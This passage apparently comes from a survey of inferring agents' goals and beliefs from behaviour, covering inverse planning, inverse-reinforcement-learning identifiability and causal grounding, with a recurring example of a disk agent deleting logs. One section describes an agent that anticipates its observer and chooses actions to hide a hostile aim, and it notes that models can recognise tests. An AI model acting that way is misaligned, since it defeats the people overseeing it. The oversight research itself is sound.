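In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged what the agent had been aiming for at an earlier point. The correlations with their judgments were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.91 for the simple rule, but under 0.6 for the other two models. In a third experiment, 23 participants saw one or more complete paths and predicted which way the agent would go from a new starting point. The model with stops did best, with a correlation of 0.96. The changing-goal model and the simple rule each had a correlation of 0.54, and the fixed-goal model had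 no predictive value. People apparently consider different kinds of goal depending on the evidence.

The observer's choice of hypotheses also affects how competent the agent looks. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with the rationality parameter $\beta$ at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with $\beta$ at 2. An observer who assumes one fixed goal must treat every detour as a mistake, and so will underestimate how reliably the agent pursues what it wants.

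### The food-truck experiments

The 2017 study added inferences about beliefs. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch on a campus with two parking spaces, which Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks may use. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appears, participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far space.

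Sixteen participants watched animations of this kind. They rated how much the agent liked each truck and how strongly it had initially believed that the far space held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. When the far space turned out to be empty, participants could no longer tell from the same walk there and back which of the two missing trucks the agent had hoped for.

In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online knew the agent's preferences but couldn't see where three food carts were. They had to work out the locations from the agent's path, allowing for the chance that a cart the agent liked was closed. An observer who trusted the disk agent's aims could reason similarly about a folder that only the agent had opened. If the agent read the files and then deleted them, the observer could infer that they were probably duplicates.

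Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two cut-down versions and a rule that used only the direction of movement. The table gives the correlation of each with people's judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
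| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made it worse at judging desires. If the student had known which truck was behind the building, he would have had no reason to walk round it, so his detour would not have been evidence of what he liked. The effort of walking matters because a detour is good evidence of a strong desire only if the agent would rather have avoided it. The movement rule did nearly as well as the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to the ratings, and another 48 for the hidden carts.

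These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people, not whether it is right about the agent. The agents were shapes on a screen, moving along paths the researchers had designed. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may think others are more rational than they are. They also excluded five of the 78 scenarios in the first experiment from the analysis because those scenarios didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent, so the high correlations don't measure how well the model would do with an irrational one. If an AI agent chooses its actions without anything like beliefs and desires, a human observer and the model could agree about it and both be wrong.

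### Separating a mistaken belief from a hostile aim

The disk agent's deletion is like the student's walk, except that the user starts out less sure what the agent could see. Suppose the user now considers the three explanations equally likely. The table shows how likely each kind of agent would be to delete the log folder and the resulting probability of each explanation. Both depend on whether the agent read the folder's contents first. The likelihoods are again invented.

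| | Wants the log gone | Indifferent | Thinks the files are duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of deletion, folder unread | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Posterior, folder unread | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Likelihood of deletion, folder read | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Posterior, folder read | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

If the agent never looked inside the files, we can't tell from the deletion whether it was hostile or mistaken. An agent that looked inside after mistaking them for duplicates should have discovered its error and left them alone. The remaining 0.10 allows for the chance that it misread them.

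Reading the folder does not help distinguish hostility from indifference. The ratio between them is 1.76 to 1 in both cases, because neither agent's choice depends on what the files are. To distinguish them, the user needs a different test, such as the smaller log folder in the previous section.

The decision to look is also evidence. An agent that is unsure whether the files are duplicates has a reason to open the folder if it would mind losing the originals, but not if it is indifferent. The figures above take the reading as given, so they leave out this evidence. They also depend on the agent having taken in what it read, but a record of commands shows only that it opened the files.

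### When the agent plans badly

In the models so far, the agent correctly calculates the value of every action, given its beliefs, and then sometimes fails to pick the best one. Real agents often go wrong earlier, when planning, by considering too few options or looking too few steps ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) aims to infer the goal of such an agent while it is still acting.

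Suppose the disk agent goes through a list of folders and deletes the first one that is large enough, and the log folder comes before the temporary files. An indifferent agent that plans like this will delete the log every time. If the user thinks there is an even chance that an indifferent agent works this way, the likelihood of deletion under indifference rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If the agent reads the log folder and then deletes it, the probability of hostility is now 0.51 instead of 0.59, and that of indifference is 0.43 instead of 0.34. An observer who overlooks lazy planning will tend to attribute its results to motives. The user could easily check for it by putting the temporary files first in the list.

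People seem to allow for another person's mistakes by watching a little longer. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), participants played a treasure hunt in which they could pay a small cost to watch another player who knew where a needed amulet was. The researchers' model inferred the other player's goal and beliefs, and kept watching only while the expected information was worth the cost. The number of steps the model watched correlated at 0.83 with the number people watched. When the researchers added two more possible amulet locations to one map, both people and the model watched about seven steps instead of three. But people often watched one or two steps more than the model, and the researchers suggest they did this in case the last move had been a mistake.

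### Language models as part of the observer

Until recently, a researcher had to list every possible belief and goal by hand and specify how each led to action. This is feasible for a scenario with three food trucks, but not for an agent working on a real computer. Language models can suggest explanations for almost any situation, but they are less reliable at judging how likely each one is.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) showed this with a restaurant version of the food-truck task. An agent passed an open Chinese restaurant, found that the Japanese one was closed, and went back to the Chinese one. The language model GPT-4o was given 20 equally likely hypotheses about the agent's tastes. When the researchers asked it directly for final probabilities, it gave the correct hypothesis (Japanese first,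 then Chinese, then Mexican) only 1.2%, down from 5%. Their combined method used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each action was under each hypothesis, then updated the probabilities step by step, and gave the correct hypothesis 48.4%. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, apparently because it ended up at the Chinese restaurant.

A researcher still had to decide which mental states that system should consider. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated this step as well. Given a story and a question, AutoToM works as follows:

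1. A language model extracts what happened at each step and proposes the smallest set of mental states that could answer the question.
2. It suggests a few possible values for each, such as "believes the roses are fresh", and the system discards the implausible ones.
3. It estimates each probability in the formula, and the system combines them by Bayes' rule.
4. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another mental state or an earlier step of the story and tries again.

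In one test story, a florist starts arranging roses that a monkey has damaged without her knowledge. AutoToM first used only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believed, and estimated a 50% probability that she thought they were fresh. It then added her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses presumably thinks they are fresh.

AutoToM answered an average of 80.9% of questions correctly across five collections of such questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it was using. The gap was largest on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching for objects in a simulated home, where AutoToM scored 75.5% and GPT-4o scored 44.0%. Versions in which researchers chose the mental states by hand scored slightly higher overall, at 82.7%. The system was less accurate and needed more computation when it used every step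 of a story instead of selecting the relevant ones.

AutoToM's remaining errors came from irrelevant hypotheses, poor probability estimates when several hypotheses were similar, and failures to notice that some mental state mattered. Its rule for when to stop is also a concern for anyone judging an AI agent, because it scores a set of mental states by how certain an answer the set gives, minus a small penalty for size, and a certain answer can still be wrong. With the folder unread, the correct conclusion about the disk agent is an even split between hostility and error. AutoToM would keep adding mental states in response to that split, and would still return a single answer in the end.

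Another approach is to improve the probability estimates. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained a small language model to predict what people with given goals and beliefs would do in a simulated home. They then adjusted a much larger model by multiplying its probability for each action by the ratio of the small model's probability after training to its probability before. This gave the large model the benefit of the training while preserving its broader knowledge. The system scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA, while people scored 93.0%. More capable language models have since replaced all of those in these comparisons, so the size of the gaps is out of date. Combining the methods is still useful because a user can inspect each probability and see which one produced the verdict.

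The more recent *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses no language. It learns from the paths of simulated pedestrians who have fixed tastes and may wrongly believe that some of 24 destinations are closed. One part of the network estimates a pedestrian's desires and another its beliefs, and the system predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path. If a pedestrian used to visit a place often but has recently avoided it, that is evidence that the pedestrian thinks the place is closed. A user can also change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes. When the researchers marked a place as closed in a pedestrian's beliefs, the predicted chance of a visit fell, though not in a simple way.

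This system learned to separate beliefs from desires because the simulator supplied the true values of both during training. Doering and colleagues explicitly do not claim that behaviour alone would have been enough. Nobody has such labels for the disk agent. A user could build test agents with known aims and beliefs and train on those, but would have to assume that the disk agent's behaviour reflects its mind in the same way as theirs does.

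### When the agent knows about the observer

All these methods assume that the agent would have acted the same way if no one were observing it. But an agent that knows someone is drawing conclusions from its actions may choose those actions to influence the conclusions. For example, a cook teaching a beginner will make a point of washing her hands where the beginner can see her after she touches raw chicken.

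Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher of this kind. The observer computes the probability $P_{\text{obs}}(R|\tau)$ of a reward function $R$ after seeing a path $\tau$, in the way Bayesian IRL does. The teacher picks a path according to how strongly it would lead the observer to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau|R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R|\tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'} P_{\text{obs}}(R|\tau')^{\alpha}}$$

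At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the most informative path.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a small grid to one of three goals. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner where the reward was. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clearer than the other. People who were showing took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. In the second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and others cost points. People who were showing wandered over several safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, yet they earned about as many points. A standard IRL algorithm learned which tiles were safe more accurately from the paths of people who were showing, even though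 it assumed they were only doing the task.

Those people wanted the observer to succeed, but the same reasoning can help an agent that wants the observer to fail. Ho and colleagues did not test this case. In the disk example, an agent that wants the log gone looks 59% likely to be hostile if it reads the folder before deleting it, but only 39% likely if it doesn't. If it knows this, it should delete the folder without reading it. A negative $\alpha$ in the formula describes such an agent, and at $\alpha = -5$ it would skip the reading about 89% of the time.

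A user who suspects this has to recalculate. Suppose the other two kinds of agent read the folder half the time. If the agent deletes the folder unread, the probability that it is hostile is now 53%. If it reads the folder first, the probability is only 24%, because a hostile agent would so rarely do that. The evidence has reversed, so a hostile agent that anticipates the user's new reasoning would open the folder before deleting it. The user can escape this regress by watching an agent that doesn't know it is being watched, but some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

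## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Seeing the disk agent delete more logs in the same way would not show why it deletes them. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it uniquely. An agent's reward function is not identifiable from its behaviour in a single environment, even if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer knows its whole policy. If the observer also doesn't know how rational the agent is, the reward function is not identifiable from behaviour in any number of environments.

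### What a rational agent leaves open

As Ng and Russell noted, a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with no preferences can therefore act exactly like one that wants logs gone, so any method that always recognises the first agent must sometimes misjudge the second. They require a method to be right only about agents that do have preferences. This problem is specific to optimal agents. Under Boltzmann rationality, an agent with no preferences chooses at random, which is why a run of ten log deletions could count as evidence against indifference.

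Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, just as listing prices in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which item is cheapest. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step has no effect either if the task never ends. But if the agent can end the task, a bonus for every step gives it a reason to keep going.

Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is less obvious. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states in which the task is over. Then replace the reward function $R$ with

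$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Suppose the disk agent must open the log folder before deleting it, gets 0 for opening and 10 for deleting, and counts later rewards in full ($\gamma = 1$). Let the potential be 0 at the start, 5 while the folder is open and 0 at the end. Opening now earns $0 + 5 - 0 = 5$ and deleting earns $10 + 0 - 5 = 5$. The rewards have changed from (0, 10) to (5, 5), but the total is still 10.

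With rewards of (5, 5), opening the folder earns 5, but stopping there earns $0 + 0 - 5 = -5$, which cancels the gain. An observer who looked only at the reward for opening might wrongly conclude that the agent enjoys reading logs. With a potential of 1,000 instead of 5, opening earns 1,000 and deleting earns −990, so the agent seems to hate deleting logs and to do it only because stopping would earn −1,000. All three reward functions produce the same behaviour, because the added terms cancel along any path, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every path from there. An observer therefore can't tell what an agent wants from the reward for a single action, or even from its sign.

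Chance adds another ambiguity, because when an action can have several outcomes, only their average reward affects the agent's choice. An observer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing the predicted behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. The observer can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens. For example, if deleting a log has never left a copy behind, the agent's behaviour doesn't show how much it would value a deletion that did.

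An agent may also avoid an option because it can't take it. If the disk agent lacks permission to delete temporary files, it will delete the log folder every time, even if it has no preference between them. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to infer preferences and prohibitions together from 20 paths across a small grid. Half the paths came from a simulated walker that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden several ordinary squares that neither walker had any reason to visit.

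### Which ambiguities matter

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the observer's question. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with various kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent produced it. The table covers four kinds of data. "Comparisons" are judgements about which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and the last two columns assume that the environment stays the same.

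| Data | What stays open | Finds the best policy? | Ranks all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann policy, known $\beta$ | Potential shaping, and moving reward between outcomes of one action | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons with Boltzmann errors, known $\beta$ | Rewards for impossible events | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons without errors | Scale, and in some environments more | Not always | Not always |

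Errors make the data more informative if the observer knows how they arise. If someone makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, the frequency of their mistakes shows how close the options are, whereas perfect choices would show only which option is better.

An observer who only wants a machine to copy the disk agent can ignore most of these ambiguities, but they matter for predicting how the agent would act under new conditions. Suppose that 1% of deleted logs have a surviving copy, and that the inferred reward for deletion is −1,000 when the log is lost and 99,000 when a copy survives. The average is zero, so these rewards fit an agent that doesn't care about deletion. If the share of logs with copies rises to 2%, the average becomes +1,000, and an agent with the same reward function would be eager to delete. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the chances of the outcomes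 have changed, even slightly, the average inferred reward could take any value. Their result requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out, as they would for an agent that cares whether the records survive.

### Getting more from several environments

An observer can rule out some of the possible goals by watching the agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh distinguish the ambiguity that such experiments can remove from the ambiguity about the scale of the rewards and any constant added to them, which they regard as a choice of units. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. Some of its routes pass through square y, and the observer can't tell whether the agent values y or is only passing through. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away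 and y at most 4, which shows that it values y and roughly how much compared with x.

They proved that an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere needs surprisingly few experiments:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states, and keep the winners until only the state it values most remains. Find the one it values least in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states.
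3. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a 30% chance of the worst state, the state's value is 70% of the way from worst to best.

One experiment can test many states at once, so with 1,000 states, fewer than 30 experiments would determine every state's value to within 1% of the range. Such environments would be hard to build for a mouse, but someone testing an AI agent on a simulated disk can come much closer. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, which requires it to understand each new set of rules.

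Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave a similar result for agents that follow the softmax rule of maximum causal entropy IRL. The reward functions that fit a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. On a disk with 100 states and 3 actions in each, there are 300 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 200 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining 100 are the values of $v$. They stay free because a choice reflects the immediate reward and the value of what comes next together, and the observer sees only the choice.

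Changing the discount factor can show which of these reward functions an agent has. Suppose the first gives 0 for opening the log folder and 10 for deleting it, and the second gives 5 for each step. Under both, the agent could instead delete the temporary files at once for a reward of 6. At $\gamma = 1$, the log folder is worth 10 under either reward function, so the agent chooses it. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth $0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$ under the first and $5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$ under the second, so only an agent with the second would still choose it.

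Cao and colleagues proved that two policies for the same reward function determine it up to an added constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. They also explain that if the differences are too small, a small error in estimating either policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

An observer with only one environment can still get a single answer by adding an assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues describe the usual one, which fixes the reward of a reference action in every state. If stopping always earns zero, (5, 5) is ruled out because it includes a penalty of 5 for stopping with the folder open, and only (0, 10) is left. But if the agent does mind stopping halfway, the assumption is false, and the observer can't discover this from the agent's choices in that environment.

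### When the agent may be irrational

Everything so far depends on knowing how the agent turns its preferences into actions. Rawat and Rust note that economists and machine learning researchers both assume the agent maximises expected reward given its beliefs. People often don't, and an AI agent may not either.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns $R$ into a policy $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$. They suppose that the observer already knows $\pi$ and so can predict the agent's action in every situation. The observer then has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

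The disk agent's policy of deleting log folders splits in at least these ways:

- A rational planner with a reward for the log's absence. The agent wants the log gone and acts accordingly.
- An anti-rational planner with the opposite reward. The agent treasures the log and always does whatever is worst by its own standards.
- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The agent deletes logs whatever it values, and in fact it values nothing. (The indifferent agent of earlier sections was different. It chose rationally between folders that it valued equally.)

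Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy. Observing the agent in new environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity. An anti-rational agent that values logs will act the same as a rational agent that hates them in every environment, because its reversed preference and reversed planning cancel out.

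A machine that tries to help someone by inferring their preferences could make serious mistakes. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The idea of an anti-rational agent seems needlessly complicated, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't pick out the right pair. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

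Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the policy is 10,000 bits long. Running that planner on that reward function gives the policy, so the policy takes only slightly more than 10,000 bits to specify. With a few more bits, the policy can be turned into an indifferent planner with zero reward, or into a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Both explanations only restate what the agent does, yet they are always close to the simplest available. The anti-rational explanation is also about as simple as the rational one, since the two differ only by two minus signs.

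The argument so far is a proof, assuming a programming language in which such operations are short. The remaining claim, that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the empty ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, people offered different prices for goods after seeing irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such effect. It would also need judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and even from day to day for one person.

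Explanations that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, one that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. This weakens the argument in some places, but it does little to rule out the anti-rational planner. A program that looks for the largest number is the same length as one that looks for the smallest, and which explanation comes out a few bits shorter depends on the programming language.

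The conjecture is about people, and it may fail for some machines. A chess program can consist of a short search procedure and a reward for winning, which together generate an enormous policy. Its real planner and reward function are then probably among the simplest explanations. Simplicity would no longer count against them, but it would still not single them out, because the empty explanations can contain the same short program. It is unclear whether the disk agent is like this, since training produced its behaviour and nobody wrote down a planner.

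Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem even if simplicity is measured differently. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising slow programs doesn't help. Measuring the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each of the empty explanations has one trivially simple part.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and compare this to David Hume's point that no description of what is implies what ought to be.

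Such assumptions can be modest. Assuming that the disk agent does better by its own standards than it would by acting at random rules out both the anti-rational and the indifferent planner. It does not rule out the planner that grabs a reward for whatever it does, because the agent is perfect by that standard. To exclude that planner, the observer could also assume that agents care about outcomes, such as which files exist, and not about actions as such. These assumptions seem safe for people because the observer is also a person. They may be less safe for an AI agent, which is less familiar and might act out of a habit left over from training that serves no outcome.

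Another reply is to model the agent's biases explicitly, as Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this method as Bayesian inference about both preferences and specific biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly afterwards. Observers who assume that all mistakes are random go wrong here, because a biased agent repeats the same mistake and so appears to want the result.

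For example, suppose the disk agent divides the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + d$. Deleting the log gives it space worth 4 at once and causes a loss of 10 three steps later. When the choice is immediate, the agent compares 4 with $10/4 = 2.5$ and deletes the log. When the choice is ten steps away, it compares $4/11 \approx 0.36$ with $10/14 \approx 0.71$ and plans to keep the log. An observer who allows for this bias can explain both the plan and the deletion with one reward function, in which the log is worth more than the space. Without allowing for it, the observer has to treat either the plan or the deletion as a mistake, and will probably decide the plan was the mistake if the agent deletes logs often.

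This works only if the observer has thought of the right bias. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) instead tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that could represent many kinds of bias. In one version, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the network started out as a noisily rational planner and then adapted to the demonstrations, which amounts to assuming that the agent is nearly rational. In another, it learned from tasks where the researchers already knew the reward function, and these known rewards supplied the information that behaviour alone lacks.

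*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) leaves out the planner and trains a model on tasks with known rewards to infer the reward directly from behaviour. Both methods assume that the agent makes the same kinds of mistake on new tasks as on the training tasks.

The same action can fit two opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

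If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would distinguish the explanations only if the observer understood the program correctly. For example, a variable named "win probability" might not contain a probability of winning. The same problem arises when interpreting a neural network, whose internal states don't have names to suggest what they represent.

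### How much a small error costs

No assumption about the planner will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how far a slightly wrong assumption can mislead the observer depends on which model the observer assumes. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, any departure from it can mislead. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward function still has the right best policy as long as the agent takes its best action more often than any other in every situation, however it chooses among the rest. Occasional slips therefore do no harm under Boltzmann rationality, but systematic ones can, such as always deleting the first large folder on a list.

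An observer who wants to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, needs a more accurate model of the agent. With the Boltzmann model, the only error that leaves the ranking intact is an error in $\beta$. The theorem assumes unlimited data and allows rewards of any size, so a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward. In the earlier worked example, changing $\beta$ could reverse the verdict on the agent because the observer had only a few choices to learn from and two reward functions of fixed size to compare.

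In these results, an inferred reward function that was almost right still counted as wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error instead. They defined a distance between two reward functions that is 0 if both functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They found that, even on this scale, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce large errors in the inferred reward function.

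Errors in the observed policy matter most when preferences are weak. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that values deleting the log by 0.01 units deletes it 50.25% of the time, and one that values keeping it by 0.01 units deletes it 49.75% of the time. It would take about 150,000 choices to tell with 95% confidence which option such an agent prefers. The distance ignores the strength of a preference, so it counts mistaking one agent for the other as the largest possible error. That seems too harsh for predicting the disk agent, because the two agents behave almost identically, but the direction of a weak preference matters a great deal if a machine would pursue the inferred reward as far as it could.

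Because of potential shaping, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose the disk agent doesn't care whether it opens a folder and closes it again, and its discount factor is 0.99. An observer who assumes 0.98 might infer a reward of 980 for opening and −1,000 for closing. Under the assumed factor these rewards cancel, since $980 - 0.98 \times 1{,}000 = 0$, so they fit the agent's indifference. Under the real factor the total is $980 - 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = -10$, so the same rewards describe an agent that avoids opening a folder and closing it again.

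Wrong transition probabilities cause errors in the same way as changing the share of logs with copies from 1% to 2%. An observer makes this kind of error about the mistaken disk agent by assuming the agent knows what its deletion will do.

These are worst cases. The observer in the example could also have correctly inferred a reward of zero for both actions, and most priors would favour that over numbers close to 1,000 that happen to cancel. The theorems show that the data and the model alone cannot guarantee a good answer, but they do not show how often a sensible method would give a bad one. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate reward functions may avoid some of the failures, provided the candidates still include the true one.

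Later work mostly keeps the assumed planner and tries to limit the harm from errors in it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for an agent that is slightly mistaken about its objective, by assuming that it acts exactly as the model predicts for some nearby reward function. This is the one kind of error that Skalse and Abate's theorems permit. An error in the assumed $\beta$ is a special case. The upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of that error, so it is 25 times as high for a 50% error as for a 10% error. The assumption doesn't cover mistakes that no nearby reward function would produce.

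When the model is wrong in that way, the output may not show it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method still returns a well-defined reward function, which may not be the agent's own. A user could prevent the errors from potential shaping by allowing only rewards for the files left on the disk at the end. But if the disk agent does care about reading logs, the method would then have to attribute its visits to the log folder to something else, such as a wish to delete them.

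## What behaviour reveals about beliefs and future choices

Most of the methods so far assume that the observer knows how the environment works and has to find out what the agent values. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and has unlimited records of its actions and their outcomes, but does not know how the agent thinks the world works. This limits what the observer can predict about the agent's choices when conditions change.

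Suppose the disk agent wants to free space without losing records. In the past, folders named "backup_copy" nearly always had duplicates elsewhere, and it deleted them without harm. An administrator now renames every log folder "backup_copy". If the agent knows that renaming a folder doesn't duplicate it, it will leave the logs alone, but if it believes the name makes a folder safe to delete, it will delete them. Its past deletions fit either belief, because until now the name nearly always meant that a duplicate existed.

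### Causal models and grounding

A structural causal model consists of a probability distribution over hidden factors and an equation for each variable that computes its value from those factors and other variables. An intervention, written $do(Z=1)$, replaces the equation for $Z$ with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting a variable is therefore different from observing it. For example, finding a folder called "backup_copy" is evidence of a duplicate, but giving a folder that name yourself is not.

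Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model and made the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They don't claim that the model's equations exist inside the agent. They call any probability that follows from this model a belief. The utility $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, and the observer can measure it.

They also assume grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if it is right about the effects of its own decisions there:

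$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

Here $V$ stands for all the recorded variables, $\hat{P}_d$ for the probabilities the agent expects after decision $d$, and $P_d$ for the real ones. A grounded disk agent knows how often deleting a folder with a given name loses a record. It may still be wrong about what happens when somebody renames the folders, because grounding covers only the agent's own decisions in the original environment. In that environment, the observer can predict the agent's choice by working out which decision gives the best results.

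### Two models behind the same data

In the paper's main example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, also recorded as 0 or 1, affects the outcome, but the treatment doesn't change blood pressure. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but nobody records which kind a patient is. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

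The table compares two models the AI might have. Each pair lists the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes (both models) | Outcomes on the second drug, model A | Outcomes on the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
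| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

An AI with either model is grounded, because both models give the right probabilities for the hospital's existing patients. For patients on the second drug, an AI with model A expects 0.2 from treatment 0 and 0.8 from treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.8 and 0.4, so it chooses treatment 0. More data on existing patients would not distinguish the models, because they disagree only about what the drug does to patients whose blood pressure would otherwise be 0.

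The observer can still work out a range for the AI's expected utility under each treatment. The drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is 1 anyway. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The data don't rule out the other 60% all doing well or all doing badly under either treatment. The range must therefore be 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1 and 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0.

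Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two expected utilities the preference gap. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$, its value under model B. The gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. Since both lower bounds are negative, each treatment is worse under some model that fits the data, and the observer can't rule out either choice. The data have only narrowed the range, since either gap could have been −1 at the start.

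### When an observer can rule out a choice

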